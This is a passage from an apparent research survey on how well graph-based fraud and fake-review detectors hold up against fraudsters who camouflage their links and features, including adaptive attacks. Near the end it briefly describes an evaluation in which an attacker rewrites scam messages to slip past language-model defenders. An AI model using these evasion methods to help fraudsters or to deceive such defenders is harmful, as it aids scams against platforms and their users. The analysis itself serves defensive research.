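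Heijmans and colleagues present this attack as a worst case, in which the attacker knows the detector's weights and all the labels, and can redirect any payment in the network, including those of honest customers. A real launderer controls only some accounts, and loses any money sent to a stranger for cover unless the stranger sends it back. The experiments show that these detectors are sensitive to who pays whom, but a launderer could make only a fraction of the simulated changes.

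### Limits of the MonTi experiments

MonTi is the only attack on fraud or bot graphs described here that was run against CARE-GNN, PC-GNN and GAGA, so most of what we know about how these detectors behave under attack comes from one study with important restrictions.

Choi and colleagues merged all relations into a single graph, although all three detectors normally treat each relation separately. On YelpChi, this mixes the same-author edges, which are the most informative, with 3.8 million others. GAGA's AUROC on the merged graph was 89.6, about 5 points below the score its designers reported with three relations. A gang would also find it hard to dilute the links between fake reviews by the same author, because a new account cannot add reviews under an old account's name. The detectors might therefore resist the attack better if the relations were kept separate. Choi and colleagues plan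 to extend the attack to graphs with multiple relations.

The simulated platform also doesn't retrain, and nobody reads the 25 new reviews or asks why they appeared together. A gang on LifeIns would have to file 19 extra insurance claims, each of which takes effort and could set off an investigation. But the attack barely changed detection elsewhere in the graph. CARE-GNN mislabelled 18.72% of the other test articles on GossipCop-S before the attack and 18.65% after it, so a platform that monitored only its overall error rate would miss the attack.

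Choi and colleagues left out several strong detectors. They excluded BWGNN, SplitGNN and DGA-GNN, saying that these cannot handle nodes added after training. This reason is doubtful for BWGNN, because its filters are powers of the graph Laplacian, which can be computed for a graph with new nodes. GADBench also includes tests of BWGNN on nodes it had not seen in training. Choi and colleagues also did not attack tree ensembles with neighbour averages, which had the best scores in GADBench. New accounts would change those averages too, but nobody has measured how much this would change the trees' predictions.

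No experiment isolates the effect of heterophily or class imbalance. The three graphs contain 23.6%, 14.5% and 1.0% fraud. CARE-GNN and PC-GNN lost least on the most imbalanced graph, but the attack fooled GCN and GAT almost completely there. The graphs also differ in density, feature type, share of labelled nodes and caps, and the published statistics omit homophily. Choi and colleagues could learn something from their existing results by sorting the targeted frauds by fraud-node homophily before the attack and comparing how many in each group escaped. Rewiring one fraud graph in steps, which is also missing from the benchmarks, would give a firmer answer if the same attack ran at each step with the same caps.

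## Tests of defences against manipulation

FRAUDAR (2016), which is not a GNN, has the firmest guarantee against camouflage. It scores groups of accounts, and adding links to honest products cannot lower a group's score. Fraudsters can still evade it by spreading their activity over more accounts. Most later defences have been tested only against simulated attackers who did not tailor their attacks to the defence. In the one test of a fraud defence where the attacker knew the model's weights, detection fell sharply.

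### FRAUDAR: scoring groups by density

Hooi, Song and colleagues (2016), in *FRAUDAR*, rely on something that sellers of fake reviews can hardly avoid. To change a product's rating, their accounts must post many reviews of the products that pay them, which creates an unusually dense region in the graph. The nodes in this graph are accounts and products, and each edge is a review. The score of a group $S$ of accounts and products is

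$$g(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(i,j)\in S}\frac{1}{\log(d_j+5)}$$

The sum runs over the reviews inside the group, and $d_j$ is the total number of reviews of product $j$. Reviews of popular products count for less because such products attract many reviewers anyway.

Suppose 20 accounts are paid to review the same 10 gadgets, which nobody else reviews. The group has 30 members (the accounts and the gadgets) and 200 reviews, each with a weight of 0.31. Its score is the total weight divided by the number of members, or 2.07. If each account then reviews 50 popular products as cover, the score stays the same because those reviews lie outside the group and each gadget still has 20 reviews. If the weight instead depended on how many reviews an account had posted, the cover reviews would lower the score from 2.46 to 1.60.

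The gang can still lower its score in other ways. If each gadget also had 180 honest reviews, the group would score 1.25. Hooi and colleagues argue that sellers who buy reviews have trouble getting honest ones, but a popular product already has honest reviews when its seller buys a few fake ones. The gang could also post its 200 reviews from 200 accounts, which would lower the score to 0.30 but require ten times as many accounts.

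To find the densest group, FRAUDAR starts with the whole graph, repeatedly deletes the node that contributes least, and returns the best-scoring group found along the way. Hooi and colleagues proved that this group, $\hat S$, scores at least half the maximum, so no other group can score more than twice as much. Suppose a fraud group has $m$ accounts and $n$ products, and at least a share $\lambda$ of each product's reviews are fake. Each product then has at most $m/\lambda$ reviews, which sets a minimum weight for each fake review. The group can therefore contain at most

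$$2(m+n)\,g(\hat S)\,\log(m/\lambda+5)$$

fake reviews. If investigators check $\hat S$ and find it honest, this formula limits how much fraud any group they missed can contain. The limit is loose if honest users form dense groups of their own, and Hooi and colleagues note that fraud groups much sparser than these will probably escape.

*FRAUDAR: Bounding Graph Fraud in the Face of Camouflage* assumes that fraudsters know the graph and the detector. It tests FRAUDAR by adding 200 fraudulent accounts and 200 products whose sellers bought reviews to a sample of Amazon reviews. In three cases the accounts were fake and used no camouflage, random camouflage or camouflage aimed at popular products. In the fourth, they were hijacked honest accounts. FRAUDAR's F1 was above 0.95 in all four cases once each fraudulent account reviewed at least eight (4%) of the added products. Honest accounts averaged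 little more than one review, so fraudulent groups this dense were easy to spot.

In a Twitter graph of 41.7 million users, FRAUDAR found 4,031 accounts that followed, on average, 68% of the same 4,313 accounts. People who did not know which accounts FRAUDAR had selected judged 57% of a sample of these followers to be fraudulent, deleted or suspended, compared with 25% of unselected accounts with similar follower counts. The other 43% of the sampled followers showed no such signs, so a platform that suspended the whole group might have punished many honest users.

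### Nash-Detect: a game between spammers and detectors

In *Robust Spammer Detection by Nash Reinforcement Learning*, Dou, Ma and colleagues (2020) tested FRAUDAR and four other detectors against spammers who choose which accounts to use to avoid detection. They measured how much the undetected fake reviews would raise the promoted products' revenue. By an earlier estimate from Yelp data, revenue depends on a product's average rating and, separately, on its average rating from established "elite" accounts. Dou and colleagues counted accounts with more than ten reviews as elite.

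The table gives the estimated effect on revenue in the YelpChi data after each detector removes the 1% of reviews it scores as most suspicious.

| How the spammer picks accounts | FRAUDAR | Other four detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Elite, to evade detectors that spread suspicion through the graph | 1.42 | 4.89–4.91 |
| Elite, to evade FRAUDAR | 4.90 | 4.90–4.91 |
| Elite, to evade detectors of suspicious behaviour | 3.07 | 4.90–4.91 |
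| Elite, at random | 4.90 | 4.90–4.91 |
| New accounts, one review each | 0.58 | 0.53–0.59 |

FRAUDAR was the only detector that greatly reduced the effect of any attack with elite accounts. The attack designed to evade it succeeded, but so did picking elite accounts at random, so the spammer did not need to know the detector. Single-use accounts avoid creating dense groups, but they achieved little because the revenue formula gives new accounts little weight. Discounting reviews from new accounts would therefore complement FRAUDAR by making the cheapest way to evade its density score less profitable.

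Nash-Detect gives each review a suspicion score that is a weighted sum of the five detectors' scores. In training, a simulated spammer mixes the five attacks, using those that bring the largest gains more often, while the defender adjusts the weights to reduce those gains. The aim is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. After 50 rounds the weights had settled, and FRAUDAR was one of the two detectors that did best in the worst case.

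Dou and colleagues then tested the trained detector on new sets of spam accounts. It allowed smaller revenue gains than any single detector on two Yelp datasets, but on the third, FRAUDAR alone did better. The test accounts in that dataset had posted more reviews than those in training, which made the dense groups easier for FRAUDAR to find.

The test spammer used the five attacks from training equally often instead of searching for the best response to the finished detector. It also posted fake reviews only on the products it was promoting, with no cover reviews. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that a spammer could use a strategy missing from training. The game therefore protects against mixtures of known attacks. The detectors it combines do not include a GNN.

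### GLSGNN: learning a cleaner graph

Wu and colleagues built a GNN called GLSGNN that tries to undo an attack by changing the graph. It first uses singular value decomposition (SVD) to write the table of all links, $A$, as a product $U\Sigma V^\top$. This splits the graph into patterns ordered by importance. Many earlier defences keep only the strongest patterns, which discards detail. GLSGNN keeps them all and adjusts $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ during training, together with a network that learns how much weight to give each neighbour. Their product, with negative values set to zero, gives a revised graph $\hat A$. Training minimises

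$$L_{\text{class}} + \alpha\lVert \hat A\rVert + \frac{\beta}{2}\sum_{i,j}\hat A_{ij}(y_i-y_j)^2 + \gamma\lVert \hat A - A_0\rVert$$

The first term is the usual classification error. The second favours a sparse graph, since added links make it denser. The third penalises links between fraudulent and honest nodes, and the last keeps the revised graph close to the starting one, $A_0$. (The double bars are the square root of the sum of all squared entries.)

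The defence thus assumes that a clean graph is sparse and homophilous. Wu and colleagues argue that fraud is homophilous because fraudsters work in gangs and repeat their offences. That may be true of their insurance graph, which links claims from the same provider or patient, but it is not true of their second dataset, the merged Amazon graph. That graph is dense, and nearly all of a fraudster's neighbours in it are honest. The third term therefore penalises most of a fraudster's original links, such as those a paid reviewer has because she bought strings for her own guitar, as well as any added for cover.

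The penalty also depends on labels, which a model does not have for test nodes. If the model uses its own predictions instead, the penalty misses well-disguised fraudsters, as GHRN's pruning does.

The table gives AUROC on clean data and after Wu and colleagues' attack, which disguises a quarter of the frauds before training. RT-GCN and Pro-GNN are earlier robust GNNs, and GAT has no defence.

| Model | Amazon, clean | Amazon, attacked | Insurance, clean | Insurance, attacked |
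|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 91.60 | 88.32 | 68.83 | 68.61 |
| Pro-GNN | 79.10 | 79.06 | 57.13 | 61.89 |
| RT-GCN | 97.59 | 96.60 | 53.43 | 53.50 |
| GLSGNN | 96.72 | 96.46 | 72.95 | 73.29 |

GLSGNN was the best of the four on the insurance data, with or without an attack, while RT-GCN was slightly better on Amazon. GLSGNN did not lose accuracy on clean data. Its scores hardly changed under attack, but this is weak evidence of robustness because the attack had little effect on most models.

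Computation is a more serious problem. If GLSGNN keeps every pattern, $U$ and $V$ can together hold about 285 million numbers for Amazon's 11,944 users, and up to two trillion for a graph of a million accounts. Wu and colleagues used only part of the insurance data because they had limited computing resources.

### Training on simulated attacks

Heijmans and colleagues defended their money-laundering detectors with adversarial training, which includes manipulated examples in a model's training, and report that it recovers the accuracy lost under attack. They warn that it may reduce accuracy on clean data, and recommend tracking both missed laundering and blocked legitimate payments. They also point out that an attacker in a payment network can reroute individual payments between two accounts while barely changing the total flow. Defences that merge all payments between two accounts into one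 link cannot detect such a change.

*Graph-Transformer Fraud Detection with Self-Supervised Pretraining and Conformal Risk Control* (2026) describes adversarial training on features. The method shifts some payment amounts, times and descriptions, within plausible limits, in the direction that most harms the model. It then teaches the model to keep its scores stable under these changes. This realistically assumes that a fraudster can fake much of a payment record, but the simulated attacker does not change who pays whom.

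In both cases the protection depends on which changes the simulated attacker is allowed to make. A model trained on fraudsters with many added honest neighbours will probably learn to rely more on each account's own features, which would make feature camouflage more effective. An attacker who changes both neighbours and features during training would be a better test, but the model would have less information it could rely on.

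### Signals that take time or honest partners to fake

*HoloScope* (2017) looks for dense groups, as FRAUDAR does, but also for sudden bursts of activity. A gang can avoid a burst by spreading its reviews over months, but a seller who wants a quick boost may not be willing to wait. Hooi and colleagues suggest that FRAUDAR could also use review text and IP addresses. The tests described here did not measure how much device or sign-in records would improve detection under attack.

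Bayram and Cordy (2026), in *Feature-Context Consistency*, rely on an account's history with other accounts. They argue that repeated interaction makes honest accounts resemble their neighbours in predictable ways, and that a new fraudulent account cannot copy this because it doesn't control its neighbours' features. Their detector, CB-RBM, needs no fraud labels. It learns from accounts with no abuse report after a waiting period, then measures how much more plausible an account's features are given its neighbours. The smaller the increase, the more suspicious the account. They set the cut-off to flag 5% of honest accounts.

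Bayram and Cordy simulated four attacks on two graphs. One graph contains Ethereum wallets, some used for phishing, and the other contains Reddit users, some of them banned. In two of the attacks, the fraudster has no real neighbours, and they replaced the average of the neighbours' features with random noise. CB-RBM caught at least 97% of these attacks, but no group of real accounts would produce such noise. In the relation camouflage attack, the fraudster links to the ten best-connected honest accounts. CB-RBM caught 96.8% of these attacks on Ethereum and 88.2% on Reddit, possibly because well-connected accounts are not typical neighbours.

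The detector did much worse when fraudsters had ordinary neighbourhoods. Bayram and Cordy gave phishing wallets the neighbourhood averages of legitimate ones. On a detection scale from 0 to 1, these wallets scored 0.11, hardly above the 0.08 for legitimate wallets in the same test, while phishing wallets with random neighbourhoods scored 0.94. On Reddit, fraudsters with legitimate neighbourhoods scored higher, at 0.63, because the features there reveal more. Bayram and Cordy conclude that their detector detects the absence of legitimate neighbours, and that a fraudster who acquires real ones will eventually escape detection.

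This limits its use on review sites, where honest neighbours are easy to acquire. On YelpChi, Bayram and Cordy found that fraudulent reviews match their neighbours slightly better than legitimate ones do. Links in that dataset are close to random, so comparing a review with its neighbours reveals little.

Undetected fraud in the training data can also weaken the detector. When 10% of the accounts it learned from were fraudulent, the share of relation-camouflage attacks it caught fell from 80.5% to 39.0% on Ethereum but stayed at about 66% on Reddit. The 80.5% is lower than the earlier 96.8% because this test retrained the detector on fewer accounts.

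When fraud is rare, a 5% false-alarm rate also means that most flagged accounts are honest. The Ethereum graph has about 152,600 legitimate wallets and roughly 1,100 phishing wallets, so at that rate CB-RBM would flag about seven honest wallets for each phishing wallet, even if it caught every phishing wallet. However, the false-alarm rate did not rise over time. With the model and cut-off fixed on 2017 data, it was 3.1% in late 2018.

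The online test of Grad comes closer to real conditions, because it ran on WeChat Pay, whose users include fraudsters who can react. Yang and colleagues designed Grad to counter "adaptive camouflage", in which fraudsters imitate the behaviour data that platforms collect. But the test compared detectors over a single period, so it cannot show whether fraudsters changed their behaviour in response to Grad.

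### When the attacker adapts

Research on general-purpose GNNs gives reason to distrust tests without an adaptive attacker. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* tested seven well-known defences with attacks tailored to each. These attacks lowered measured robustness by 40% on average compared with attacks planned on an ordinary GCN, and almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN. The tests used citation graphs, and the results are a worst case because the attackers knew everything about the model.

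Breaking a defence often took little work. One defence removes links between nodes with dissimilar features, much as CARE-GNN's filter does, and producing a first working attack on it took about half an hour. Breaking SVD-GCN, which keeps only the strongest patterns in the graph, took three days. Its accuracy fell below 24% after changes to 2% of the links. Links to well-connected nodes were especially effective because they fit the patterns that the defence preserves. On a review site, reviewing a popular product creates such a link.

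Two of the seven defences closely resemble GLSGNN. SVD-GCN uses the same decomposition, and Pro-GNN learns a revised graph while penalising density and links between unlike nodes. The attackers broke Pro-GNN by planning their attack on simplified copies of it. GLSGNN keeps more detail than SVD-GCN, so the same attack might not work on it, but Wu and colleagues did not test this.

The table shows how far the fraud defences have faced attackers who planned against them.

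| Defence | Attack in the tests | Did the attacker plan against this defence? |
|---|---|---|
| FRAUDAR | Cover links, hijacked accounts, five spam strategies | Yes, in one of the five strategies |
| Nash-Detect | The same five strategies | Only during training |
| GLSGNN | Random disguises before training | No |
| CB-RBM | Four fixed attacks, and one using the model's weights | Yes, in the last attack |
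| CARE-GNN, PC-GNN, GAGA | MonTi's injected nodes | In part, on separately trained copies |

The attack that used CB-RBM's weights started from real frauds in their real neighbourhoods. It could change an account's features and its neighbours' average, each by a limited amount. On Ethereum, AUROC was 90 with almost no change allowed and fell to 66 with the largest. On Reddit, it fell to 42 with a moderate change and 7 with the largest, where the detector nearly always ranked a fraud as less suspicious than an honest user. A real fraudster could not adjust its neighbours' average so freely. Still, the AUROC of 90 on Ethereum with almost no change suggests that real phishing wallets are harder to detect than the simulated ones, for which AUROC was at least 97.

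An adaptive attacker doesn't have to know the model's weights. *Rethinking Fraud Safety Evaluation* (2026) tests language models that defend against scam messages, some of which are given a summary of the sender's links. After each reply, the attacker rewrites its next message, choosing the version that best keeps its fraudulent purpose while looking least suspicious. Fraudsters on a review site could similarly change their links a little at a time and keep the changes that let their accounts survive. None of the tests of graph-based detectors described here includes an attacker who learns only from which accounts the platform removes.
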